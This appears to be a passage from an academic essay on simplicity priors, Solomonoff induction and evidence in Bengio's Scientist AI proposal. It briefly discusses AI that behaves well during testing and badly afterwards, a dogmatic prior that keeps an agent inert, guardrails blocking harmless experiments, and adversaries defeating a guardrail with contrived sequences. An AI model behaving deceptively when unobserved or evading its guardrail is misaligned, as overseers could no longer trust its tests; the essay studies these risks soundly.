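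One argument for the safety of Scientist AI, discussed earlier, is that theories with a hidden agenda take more bits to write down. Whether they do depends on the language in the same way. "Behaves well during testing and badly afterwards" has the same form as grue. It is longer than "behaves well" in English and probably in Python, but shorter in some universal languages.

Muhlstein adds that ranking the languages themselves by length doesn't help, because the language used for measuring always comes out shortest. It needs no interpreter, while every other language does. Python would therefore rank behind a gruesome language if the lengths were measured in that gruesome language.

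Müller tried to avoid this dependence on one machine by averaging over all of them. The odd machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one, because it has to be given s. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally harder to imitate. Suppose a universal machine reads random bits until it starts imitating another universal machine, which then does the same, and so on indefinitely. If each machine turned up in a fixed share of the steps in the long run, that share would measure how natural it was. Weighting each machine by its share would then give an average prior that didn't depend on any particular machine.

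Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist. The proof uses an endless chain of universal machines in which the first imitates the second with probability 1/2, the second imitates the third with probability 3/4, the third imitates the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. A process that enters the chain has at least a 28.87% chance of never leaving it, so it doesn't settle into fixed long-run shares.

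The method does work on some restricted classes of machines, but then somebody has to choose the class. Consistently relabelling the outputs of any class that works, for instance by listing the speeds of gas particles before their positions, gives another class that works, and nothing marks one labelling as the right one. Müller argues from this symmetry that every attempt to remove the constant must fail, but only the result about this method is a theorem. By the tests set out earlier, a description-length prior is precise once somebody has chosen a language, but favouring short descriptions does not determine which language to use.

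### What a bad language can do

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how much damage the choice of language can cause. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI uses a Solomonoff-style prior over environments and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward.

Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow any chosen computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing". It mixes an ordinary universal prior with an environment that looks normal as long as the agent does nothing, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. The ordinary part has a small weight ε for every unit of weight on the punishing part. While the agent does nothing, both parts predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. If it acts, only the ordinary part can bring any reward. Rewards lie between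 0 and 1, so the expected reward from acting is at most ε / (1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps doing nothing for as long as it expects more than ε from that. If ε is 0.001, an expected reward that stays just above 0.001 is enough to stop it from ever acting, so it never learns that the punishment wasn't real.

Requiring short interpreters between the chosen machine and a trusted one probably would not exclude such priors. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.001, Leike and Hutter's formula gives an interpreter of at most ten bits in one direction. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mainly on the length of the description of the trusted machine and the rule, and "do nothing" is a short rule. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the choice to the trusted machine.

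Their result concerns an agent, and they contrast it with prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that some program generates, the number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the machine changes that limit by a constant. AIXI also learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

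Scientist AI only predicts, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But a guardrail can recreate the problem. If the prior makes a harmless experiment look catastrophic, the guardrail blocks it, and nobody gets the result that would have corrected the estimate. Evidence from similar experiments might still help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the usual remedy for agents is to add exploration. Leike and Hutter warn that one known exploring agent has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, but a guardrail exists to prevent such actions.

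### Does simplicity do any work?

Sterkenburg (2016) argued that the success of Solomonoff's method is due to something other than its preference for simplicity. Supporters sometimes treat that success as a justification of Occam's razor. They reason that because the method favours short programs and learns any computable pattern, favouring short programs must be a good way to learn.

The prior gives hypothesis h a weight of 2^−L(h), so the average over all hypotheses gives the data a probability of at least 2^−L(h) × P(data | h). Taking logarithms shows that the total log penalty of the average exceeds that of h by at most L(h) bits. If the true theory is 100 bits long, not knowing it in advance adds at most 100 bits to the total penalty over the whole future. By the same argument, any other weight w(h) above zero limits the added penalty to −log₂ w(h), which is also finite for every hypothesis.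 The guarantee therefore requires only that no hypothesis has zero weight. According to Sterkenburg, the argument depends on the assumption that a computable process generates the data.

Length still matters, because the limit is tight for theories with short descriptions and loose for the rest. Choosing a language amounts to choosing which truths the system will learn easily. But the theorem gives no reason why those should be the truths with short descriptions in Python.

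Neth argues that two standard defences of Solomonoff's prior conflict. When critics object that the prior depends on the choice of machine, defenders reply that all such priors almost surely converge on the same predictions with enough data. When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth shows that these approximations need not converge on the same predictions.

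The reason comes from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable method of predicting bits, one can build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the method gives the lower probability. A computer can generate this sequence because it can run the method, yet the method never learns to predict it and gives the complete sequence a probability of zero. Every computable approximation therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations can rule out different ones. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart later proved a theorem about cases where one prior rules out something to which another gives a positive probability. The second prior must then also give a positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

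Neth's result removes the guarantee of convergence, but it doesn't show that two sensible approximations will actually diverge. Putnam's sequences are also contrived to defeat one particular method, although an adversary with a copy of a guardrail might use such a sequence against it. Two laboratories could restore convergence by agreeing on a narrower set of hypotheses and giving each hypothesis a positive prior. But they would then be assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

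In a 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg notes that for any working prediction method, one can construct a universal machine that makes the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Advising developers to approximate Solomonoff's method therefore rules out no working method, and they would do better to ask which assumptions suit the data they expect.

### Human science as the standard

Bengio's 2024 post gives a partial answer. A theory that people already know doesn't need to be written out in full, because its description can refer to a scientific paper or an encyclopedia entry. Picking one entry from an encyclopedia of eight million takes only 23 bits. A new theory also has a fairly short description if it is built from familiar concepts, but a long one if it needs many new definitions.

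This is a real standard that people already share. It rules out the absurd million-bit cases, because no encyclopedia has an entry for Müller's random string. It also helps with safety. Bengio's worst case is a system that overlooks a plausible theory under which an action would be disastrous. If all recorded theories have short descriptions, the system is less likely to overlook one that humans have already thought of.

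But this settles less than it seems to. Existing encyclopedias have entries on Goodman's riddle, so grue gets a short reference too. Abandoned theories also get one, such as the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Bengio expects the data to eliminate bad theories, including conspiracy theories. The data would eliminate phlogiston, but they can't decide between theories that predict the same data. The head of research's state of mind doesn't have an encyclopedia entry at all.

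The date of the encyclopedia also matters. With a reference work from 1500, Ptolemy's astronomy would have had a short code, and Copernicus's would have needed a longer one because it had to be described in full. Such a prior can also count evidence twice. Scientists recorded many theories because experiments supported them, so a prior that favours those theories already reflects the experiments, and the same results then enter again through the likelihood.

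### Averaging over languages

Another option is to average the priors from several languages. In the example, each theory has a 100-bit description in one of the two languages, and its longer description in the other adds almost nothing to its prior probability. If the total weight is about the same in both languages, an equal mixture makes A and B almost equally probable, which is far less extreme than odds of 1,024 to 1 or 4,096 to 1. But if the first language gets a 90% share, the odds become about 9 to 1 in favour of A, so the result now depends on the choice of shares, as it did before on the choice of prior.

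Duersch and Catanach calculate the shares instead of leaving them to personal preference. As in Müller's scheme, a language gets less weight if the others need a long program to simulate it. The calculation has a unique answer for a finite list of languages. If the first language needs 10 extra bits to simulate the second, and the second needs 12 to simulate the first (the least that the lengths in the table allow), the shares are about 20% and 80%, so theory A gets a prior of about 20%.

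As Duersch and Catanach acknowledge, the remaining subjectivity is in choosing which languages to list. Averaging would still be worth doing because it protects against a single eccentric language. A theory keeps a reasonable weight if any language with a decent share of the average can describe it briefly. Averaging can't help if all the listed languages have the same bias, as languages designed by human programmers might.

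### Simplicity without counting bits

*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* proposes that the preference for simplicity can instead come from dividing the prior equally among broad theories, and then dividing each theory's share among the specific versions it allows. Complicated theories have more adjustable parts and so more versions, which leaves less of the prior for each version.

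Suppose one theory of the planets allows 10 sets of orbits and another allows 1,000. Each theory gets half the prior, split evenly among its versions, so each version of the first gets 1/20 and each version of the second gets 1/2,000. If one version of each theory fits the data equally well, the simpler theory is favoured by 100 to 1, even though the prior doesn't penalise length.

The essay concedes that it is hard to decide what counts as a broad theory. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. In the numerical example, splitting the second theory into ten theories of 100 versions each cuts the lead from 100:1 to 10:1. Treating all 1,010 versions as one theory removes the lead.

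The essay replies that we should look at what a theory claims exists and how uniform its laws are, rather than at the symbols used to write it. This helps somewhat against grue, because a theory in which emeralds keep their colour has no date to adjust, while one in which they change colour must divide its share of the prior probability among all the possible dates. But Goodman's imaginary people would answer that an emerald that stays grue does keep its colour. To reject that, we have to hold that the wavelength of the light matters and the moment of observation doesn't. Most physicists would agree, but on the basis of what they know about light rather than a rule about priors.

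A commenter on the essay points out that any such account of what exists, if it is rich enough to describe a computer, has a corresponding universal machine whose short programs match the account's simple theories. The essay itself says the best solution may be Solomonoff's prior in a language built around the right kinds of things. Scientist AI already goes partly in that direction, since its hypotheses are causal models whose variables are statements in ordinary language. Its designers would still have to decide how many bits an extra cause, such as a concealed motive, adds to a theory's length. A theory with the concealed motive starts at odds of 1,024 to 1 against if the motive adds 10 bits, but only 8 to 1 against if it adds 3.

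## When does evidence make the choice of prior irrelevant?

If a concealed motive adds ten bits to a theory, the prior odds against that theory are 1,024 to 1. Evidence can overturn such odds quickly if the competing theories predict different things. People who start from different priors then end up with nearly the same probabilities, and it hardly matters who chose the prior or why.

### How quickly evidence outweighs a prior

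The log-loss bound from the discussion of Solomonoff's prior limits how much a poor prior can worsen forecasts. If forecasts average over theories, their total log loss exceeds the true theory's by at most log₂(1 / w) bits, where w is the true theory's prior probability. If w is 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits, however long the forecasting goes on. The averaged forecasts could be a tenth of a bit worse than the true theory's every day for 100 days, but not for 200.

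When observations are independent, the logarithm of the odds favouring the true theory over a rival rises by the same average amount with each observation (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, 2024). That amount is the relative entropy, the average number of bits by which the true theory predicts an observation better than the rival does.

Suppose one theory says that a drug helps 70% of patients and another says 30%. The 70% theory is true, but it starts at odds of 1 to 1,024. Each patient who improves multiplies its odds by 7/3, a gain of 1.22 bits, and each patient who doesn't improve takes 1.22 bits away. The average gain is 0.7 × 1.22 − 0.3 × 1.22, or about half a bit per patient. At that average rate, 20 patients bring the odds to roughly even, and 40 bring them to about 750 to 1 in favour of the true theory. In about one trial in nine,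 though, the false theory would still be ahead after 40.

Overcoming a much worse prior takes only a little more evidence. If the odds against the true theory had started at a million to one, it would have taken about 20 more patients to reach even odds.

Evidence overcomes a prior far more slowly when the theories make almost the same predictions. Suppose the head of research who signed the false report would write evasively in 51% of her emails if she knew it was false, and in 49% if she believed it. Overcoming odds of 1,024 to 1 would then take about 8,700 emails. If the figures were 50.1% and 49.9%, it would take about 870,000. Even these estimates hold only if every email is separate evidence. If she might simply be an evasive writer, more evasive emails add little after the first hundred.

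### Merging of opinions

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about forecasters with different priors. The version in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) requires that neither forecaster give probability zero to an event that the other considers possible. If so, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, with probability one, as they see more of the same data.

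Evidence can bring two people's forecasts for the next observation together without resolving their disagreement about the long run. Suppose one analyst is certain that a drug helps exactly 50% of patients, while another spreads the prior evenly over every rate from 0 to 100%. If the true rate is 50%, both will eventually give similar forecasts for the next patient. But the second analyst gives any single exact rate a probability of zero, so the two will always disagree about whether the long-run share of patients helped is exactly half.

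*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the requirement about impossible events is essentially necessary for merging, but computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior can violate it. In the theorem, "with probability one" refers to a forecaster's own probability. According to *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023), the Bayesian reading of the theorem is that one forecaster believes the two sets of forecasts will converge. A forecaster whose prior excludes the truth can hold that belief and be wrong.

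The theorem's main limitation for a latent-truth objective is that it concerns future observations. One laboratory put the chance that the head of research believed her report at 80%, and the other put it at 20%. They already make the same predictions about every future document, so their opinions have merged in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, but they will never agree on whether she believed the report.

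Agreement about the hidden fact itself requires a different theorem, which Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Under this theorem, the posterior concentrates on the true value of a hidden quantity if no two values give the data the same probabilities, a condition called identifiability. The theorem excludes a set of values to which the prior gives a total probability of zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* warns that this exception is less harmless than it looks. Someone certain from the start that the hidden quantity is zero will never learn otherwise, which is consistent with the theorem because it doesn't cover the values they ruled out.

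Both theorems, as that text presents them, also assume that the parties agree on how each possible truth would show up in the data. The two analysts who disagreed about how often drug companies publish false reports don't meet that condition. They can meet it by including the companies' honesty in the hidden quantity, but then different combinations of facts and honesty may predict the same reports, in which case identifiability fails.

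### What the 2026 paper has to assume

Bengio and colleagues state two requirements that affect whether data can correct the prior. One is realizability (Requirement 3.11), under which the class of models must contain a correct one. A correct model has to give the true probability of everything, including which records end up in the dataset. They support this requirement by allowing models of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code, which should be enough to express every known scientific model.

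Every model in the class has a positive prior, but a correct model of the whole world could be enormously long. If its description took a billion bits, the log-loss bound would allow a billion bits of excess penalty. In practice, a shorter theory that is roughly right would give a more useful guarantee, because the bound holds for every theory in the average, true or false. The averaged forecasts can't do much worse than such a theory.

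When the class contains no correct theory, evidence can lead people with different priors to agree on a false one. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that the posterior then concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. Suppose a drug helps 40% of patients, but the class contains only two theories, that it helps 30% and that it helps 60%. After 1,000 patients, the data will typically favour the 30% theory by about 84 bits, which is enough to outweigh any reasonable prior and make everyone almost certain of it.

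The problem is worse when two theories are equally wrong. If the drug helps 50% of patients and the theories predict 40% and 60%, the odds between them drift at random. After 10,000 patients, there is about an 86% chance that one theory leads by more than 1,000 to 1, but which one leads is a matter of chance.

Requirement 3.16, informative data, uses mutual information, the average number of bits that learning one thing reveals about another. In simplified notation it is

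I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W) as n grows

where Dₙ is the dataset after n records, W stands for the causal models, and O is everything that anyone could observe or deduce from observations. In the long run, the dataset must therefore reveal as much about the causal models as complete observation would.

People's intentions and beliefs are not in O, so a dataset can meet the requirement without changing the prior odds about the head of research. Even for observable matters, the requirement doesn't specify how much data is enough. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether a finite dataset is informative enough for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards.

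When disasters are rare, the prior can still matter after years of evidence. Suppose one theory gives a certain kind of accident a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year and another gives it 1 in 100,000. Ten years without an accident shift the odds between them by only about 1%, so a guardrail estimating the risk would still rely almost entirely on its prior. A single accident would be strong evidence for the first theory, which makes accidents 100 times as likely.

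### Ten sources and one claim

The prior can also still matter after a large amount of evidence on a question that people could in principle check. Suppose ten sources all assert a claim x. All ten have the same accuracy, either 0.8 or 0.2, and given that accuracy, their errors are independent. An accuracy of 0.2 might describe newspapers under a censor, or people who learned the same misconception at school. Before hearing from the sources, we assign a probability of 0.5 to x and a probability of r to their accuracy being 0.8.

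If x is true, accurate sources all assert it with probability 0.8¹⁰ and inaccurate ones with probability 0.2¹⁰. If x is false, the two figures change places. For n sources, Bayes' rule gives

P(x | all n assert x) = [r × 0.8ⁿ + (1 − r) × 0.2ⁿ] / (0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ)

For ten sources, 0.2ⁿ is about a million times smaller than 0.8ⁿ, so the terms containing it barely affect the answer, which is almost exactly r.

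| Sources that assert x | Probability of x if r = 0.9 | Probability of x if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The first few reports matter because they show whether the sources tend to assert x or deny it. If they tend to assert it, either the sources are accurate and x is true, or they are inaccurate and x is false. Each further source asserts x with probability 0.8 in both cases, so an eleventh report doesn't help distinguish them. A reader with the 0.3 prior becomes slightly less confident in x as more sources agree.

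The reports also leave r unchanged, because x started at 0.5. If x had started at 1%, ten agreeing sources with r = 0.9 would raise it to only about 8%, and we would conclude that the sources were probably unreliable.

Checking the sources on other claims works much better. Suppose someone independently verifies five of their other claims and finds all five correct. Each correct claim is four times as probable from an accurate source as from an inaccurate one, so together they multiply the odds of accuracy by 4⁵, or 1,024. A sceptical reader who started at 0.3 had odds of 3 to 7 and now has odds of about 439 to 1. That reader's probability for x rises to about 0.998, while the probability for the reader who started at 0.9 rises to about 0.9999. A thousand more assertions could not have brought the two readers this close. If one of the five claims had been wrong, the sceptical reader would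 still have reached about 0.96.

This works only if accuracy on the checked claims carries over to the disputed one. A drug company may report its staff numbers and factory locations correctly and still mislead people about its trials. Suppose the sources' record has a 50% chance of carrying over, and otherwise we are back to 0.3 for this subject. The probability of x is then about 0.65. That 50% is another prior, and more checks on easy subjects won't change it.

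Bengio and colleagues assume, in their requirement 3.32, that each future variable has the same causal mechanism as some past variable. But either a person or the prior still has to determine which past claims resemble the disputed one.

### Estimating who is reliable

Statisticians met the same problem in medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. The algorithm estimates the true answers, calculates each observer's error rates as if those estimates were right, uses the error rates to improve the estimates, and repeats.

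For yes-or-no questions, estimates of this kind have an alternative that fits the records exactly as well. It reverses every inferred answer, so each observer's correct answers count as errors and their errors count as correct answers. The algorithm's starting guesses determine which of the two it reaches. People commonly use the majority's answers as those guesses, which amounts to assuming that most observers are right more often than not.

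*A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) expresses this assumption as a prior. Its Latent Truth Model treats each possible fact, such as "this person wrote this book", as a hidden variable that is true or false. For each source, the model estimates the share of true facts it lists and the share of false facts it leaves out. A bookseller that lists only first authors misses many true facts but rarely invents one, so the lack of a second author in its listing is weak evidence that the book doesn't have one.

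They gave the model a strong prior that sources rarely assert falsehoods. Without it, they warn, the model "could flip every truth while still achieving high likelihood", which would produce the mirror image again.

The modellers' prior for the book data was equivalent to having already seen each seller handle 1,010 false facts and wrongly assert only 10. The dataset contained 48,153 claims from 879 sellers, or about 55 per seller, counting a seller's omission of a possible author as a claim that this person was not one. For a typical seller, the prior therefore outweighed the data by about 18 to 1. For the film data, which had more facts, the modellers made the prior ten times as strong because they found that it had to grow with the number of facts to be effective. They deliberately prevented the data from overwhelming the prior, as data are usually expected to do.

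Zhao and colleagues checked the model against 100 books and 100 films that people had labelled by hand. It classified 99.5% of the possible authors correctly, compared with 88.0% for majority voting. For film directors, the figures were 89.2% and 82.1%, but the film data included only films with conflicting records.

The model's prior suited booksellers, who have little reason to invent authors. Zhao and colleagues varied the quality of the sources in tests on artificial data. Accuracy stayed close to 100% until quality fell below about 0.6, and the verdicts were close to random when sources asserted about 70% of the false facts. The researchers acknowledge that the model assumes few sources make mostly false claims. That assumption is much riskier for wartime news or a company's statements about its own safety record.

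The choice of prior also matters in crowdsourcing, where many paid workers label the same items. According to *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*, the performance of its algorithms "critically depends" on the prior over workers' reliability. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that this prior puts workers' average accuracy at at least one half. More elaborate models of workers' errors don't always help. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that, when each item had many labels, methods that estimate a full table of each worker's errors were less accurate on average than majority voting.

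In each of these cases, the crucial assumption is an empirical one about how often sources are right, and a sample of checked answers can test it. The 100 hand-labelled books and the five checked claims both served as such samples.

### Will facts explain the data better than beliefs do?

Scientist AI faces a similar problem on a much larger scale, since most of its training data record what people said. In Assumption 4.10, "factual latent dominance", Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough data, the models with most of the posterior probability will typically give facts about the world, rather than communication acts, a central role in explaining the data.

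They argue for this partly from cause and effect. People usually believe things because of how the world is, so a model that includes the world should predict their statements better. One fact can also help explain statements in many different settings. For example, a compound's toxicity helps explain papers, warning labels and lawsuits in several languages. Finally, facts constrain one another. Two people can make contradictory claims, but those claims can't both be true.

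These are good reasons to expect a network to represent facts, but they don't ensure that it gives those facts the right truth values. In the ten-sources example, the assumption holds under either surviving explanation because the factual variable x is central to both, but x is true in one and false in the other.

Direct measurements limit how far such a reversal can spread. A model in which everyone is usually wrong is hard to reconcile with weather reports that match thermometer readings. But a model can fit every measurement and still reverse the truth on one subject nobody has measured, such as what happened at a private meeting.

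The assumption also leaves open the earlier worry that a network might take "the drug works" to mean that doctors believe it works. What doctors believe is a fact about the world, not a communication act. Medical opinion can explain papers, guidelines and prescriptions in many countries, and in the short run it may predict them better than the drug's real effect does. Data can separate the two meanings only where opinion and measurement disagree, for example when a large trial overturns a standard treatment. To test the assumption, developers would need many such cases.

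The tests that Bengio and colleagues propose are a start. They suggest inspecting the explanations the system generates, comparing its answers about a claim with its answers about who asserted it, and checking whether its answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated.

### Concepts that survive a change of model

Two networks with different priors might agree on every forecast but divide the world into different hidden variables. It is then unclear whether "the drug works" means the same thing in both. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when a hidden variable in one model must also be present in the other. They assume the two models already give the same probabilities to some observations, which is the agreement that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees in the long run.

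When observations are split into two parts, a hidden variable mediates between them if, once we know its value, neither part gives any more information about the other. The variable is redundant if we can work out its value from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure the temperature from either of two distant regions, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives no information about the other.

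A natural latent in one model is provably a function of any hidden variable in the other model that mediates between the same two parts of the data. No other kind of mediating variable has this guarantee. Redundancy is necessary because the other model could use the first part itself as its hidden variable, since that trivially mediates between the parts. A variable with the guarantee must therefore be computable from the first part alone and, by the same argument, from the second part alone.

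The choice of prior is also irrelevant for a natural latent. The observations determine its value, so two models that agree about the observations must agree about its probability.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens only gradually. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. Either batch nearly always reveals the result of the other, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common.

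Natural latents don't always exist, and the truth of x is not one in the ten-sources example. Suppose there are instead 100 sources, in two groups of 50. We can't infer from either group whether x is true, so x is not redundant. It doesn't mediate either, because even if we knew that x was true, hearing one group assert it would suggest that the sources are accurate, which would change our forecast for the other group. The natural latent is the way the sources lean. We can infer that almost perfectly from either group, and once we know it, hearing one group no longer changes our forecast for the other. The theorem therefore guarantees that two models will share the concept of what the sources tend to say, but it doesn't guarantee that they will share the concept of whether x is true.

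Independent measurements can change this. If two large trials of a drug each show clearly whether it works, and the only thing connecting their results is the drug's real effect, that effect is a natural latent over the two trials. If both trials rely on the same flawed questionnaire, the natural latent is whatever the questionnaire measures. In the case of the head of research, investigators would need two separate sources of evidence that each showed what she knew, such as her private notes and a colleague's recording of a conversation. If neither exists, two networks can agree about every document in the case and still disagree about whether she lied.

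## Is preferring simple theories a value judgement?

A description-length prior favours the shorter of two theories even when no document could distinguish them, so a ten-bit penalty for a concealed motive would permanently favour the head of research. Philosophers of science debated whether this kind of preference is a value judgement decades before anyone proposed building it into a machine.

### Copernicus's circles

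In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in suggesting new findings. He thought scientists share these criteria but can apply them differently without anyone making a mistake, because the criteria are imprecise and often conflict.

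The choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's shows both problems. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps required a stationary Earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only in the number of circles needed to explain the rough features of planetary motion, which was one per planet instead of Ptolemy's two. Calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work with either system.

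Kuhn called these criteria values because they influence a choice without determining it. A description-length prior turns one of them, simplicity, into a rule. It counts something like the number of circles and ignores how much calculation a theory requires. A prior that counted computing steps would be just as precise, but it would give Copernicus no advantage. The rule removes the vagueness Kuhn complained about, but somebody still has to decide which kind of simplicity to measure and which language to write the descriptions in.

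Nothing in this example is moral or political. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton objects to calling criteria such as simplicity "values". People usually value things as ends, whereas simplicity is supposed to be a means of getting closer to the truth. If Norton is right, we should ask whether it is a good means.

### When a simple theory is the better bet

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Ockham's Razors* that a preference for simplicity must be justified by some other standard, and that the justification always depends on assumptions about the subject at hand. One such standard is likelihood. Suppose two students give the same wrong answers to ten multiple-choice questions, each with four wrong options. The theory that one copied from the other is simpler because a single set of mistakes explains both papers. If students who make mistakes pick wrong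 options at random, separate mistakes would match on all ten questions about once in a million cases. Copying makes a match almost certain, so the evidence favours it by a factor of about a million, whatever the prior.

Now suppose that each question has one tempting wrong answer, which 90% of mistaken students choose. Mistakes made independently would then match on all ten questions about 13% of the time, and the factor falls from a million to about eight. The simpler theory was a good bet only because of a fact about how students make mistakes.

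Bengio and colleagues rely on the same kind of argument when they expect one fact about a compound to explain many papers and warning labels. The argument is sound where the theories predict different data. It can't decide between the two theories about the head of research, because they have the same likelihood. The ten-bit penalty for a concealed motive is therefore part of what Sober calls a first prior, which contains no empirical assumptions. As Fleig-Goldstein says in seminar notes on Sober's book, observation can't justify a first prior.

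The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws higher priors even at this stage. There is a mathematical reason to do something like this. If there are infinitely many theories and their priors add up to one, at most 100 of them can have a prior of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a prior of one in a million or more. Every theory beyond some length must therefore have a tiny prior, whichever language we write the theories in. But this constrains only very long theories. A prior can still rank a 110-bit theory above a 100-bit one, or give them equal probability.

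### Belt buckles and vaccines

The values discussed so far are epistemic. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that moral ones are unavoidable too. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. They therefore have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we rightly want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

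The argument is easy to put in numbers. Let a be the cost of accepting a false hypothesis and b the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

P(hypothesis | data) > a / (a + b)

If wrongly accepting the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 99.9%. If the ratio for belt buckles is 4, the threshold is 80%. The data don't determine a or b. Rudner also pointed out that statisticians adopted their standard significance levels, such as 5% and 1%, without any rigid theoretical justification.

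The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (not the statistician Harold Jeffreys) accepted most of this but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The physician needs to be surer than the vet that it is safe, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" may be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because it would reject some batches that are safe enough for less demanding uses. If the laboratory reports a probability instead, the physician and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

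This is the natural defence of a Predictor that only outputs probabilities. Its designers don't know whether a user will be treating children or monkeys. They can let the user judge how serious an error would be, or leave that to the guardrail, where people set the thresholds openly.

Jeffrey's example also shows why designers should keep those harms out of the prior. Suppose 99% of batches are clean, a clean batch always passes the test, and a contaminated one passes 10% of the time. A batch that passes is then clean with a probability of 99.9%. The physician requires 99.95% and rejects it, while the vet requires 99% and accepts it. If a designer worried about the children lowers the prior from 99% to 90%, the probability after the test falls to 98.9%. This makes no child safer, because the physician would have rejected the batch anyway, but the vet now rejects it too. The physician's stricter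 threshold already allowed for the danger to children, so lowering the prior counts that danger twice and deprives the monkeys of good vaccine.

### Probabilities that somebody had to choose

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's kind of reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 31% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 31%, and so must also decide how much evidence is enough to accept that. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either.

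Jeffrey's answer works better for a machine than for a person. A Predictor can output a number without settling whether it is good enough. But its designers have to adopt one prior, decide when to stop training, and release the result. They can put off choosing one by spreading their uncertainty over several priors, but that requires a prior over those priors, and at some point they have to use what they have.

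Jeffrey didn't think he had solved the problem. He wrote that "we seem to have been driven to" the view that scientists should report probabilities, and he listed great difficulties with it. The first was that it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. In a footnote he pointed to the best theory then available, by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted logic to determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, but his theory allowed many functions for measuring that support, and he called the choice among them a practical decision. These functions play the role of a prior, so Jeffrey had identified the weak point in his own reply.

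Carnap distinguished questions that we ask within a language, such as whether there are black swans, from the question of which language to adopt. He held that only the first kind has a true or false answer, and that the second calls for a practical decision. Rudner thought that such practical decisions were value judgements. Bengio and colleagues measure theories in a "chosen language", and choosing it would be a practical decision in Carnap's sense. W. V. Quine replied to Carnap that the two kinds of question can't be sharply separated, because experience tests our theories and our ways of describing the world together. If Quine is right, poor predictions could give us a reason to change the description language, just as they give us a reason to change a theory. The choice of language would then depend partly on evidence, but only where a different language would lead to different predictions.

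Later critics of Jeffrey have developed Rudner's point. Daniel Steel's *Acceptance, values, and probability* (2015) argues that scientists also accept or reject the probabilities in a Bayesian analysis, so moral considerations can influence which priors and likelihoods they adopt, as well as how much evidence they require. It doesn't follow that moral considerations must influence these choices, and the vaccine example is a reason to resist their influence when many people will use the same probabilities for different purposes.

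Choices also arise before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, denies that scientists should keep values out when they weigh evidence. In her best-known case, from an earlier article, different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the pollutant dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who reports a tumour on a doubtful slide risks overregulation, while one who reports none risks leaving people exposed.

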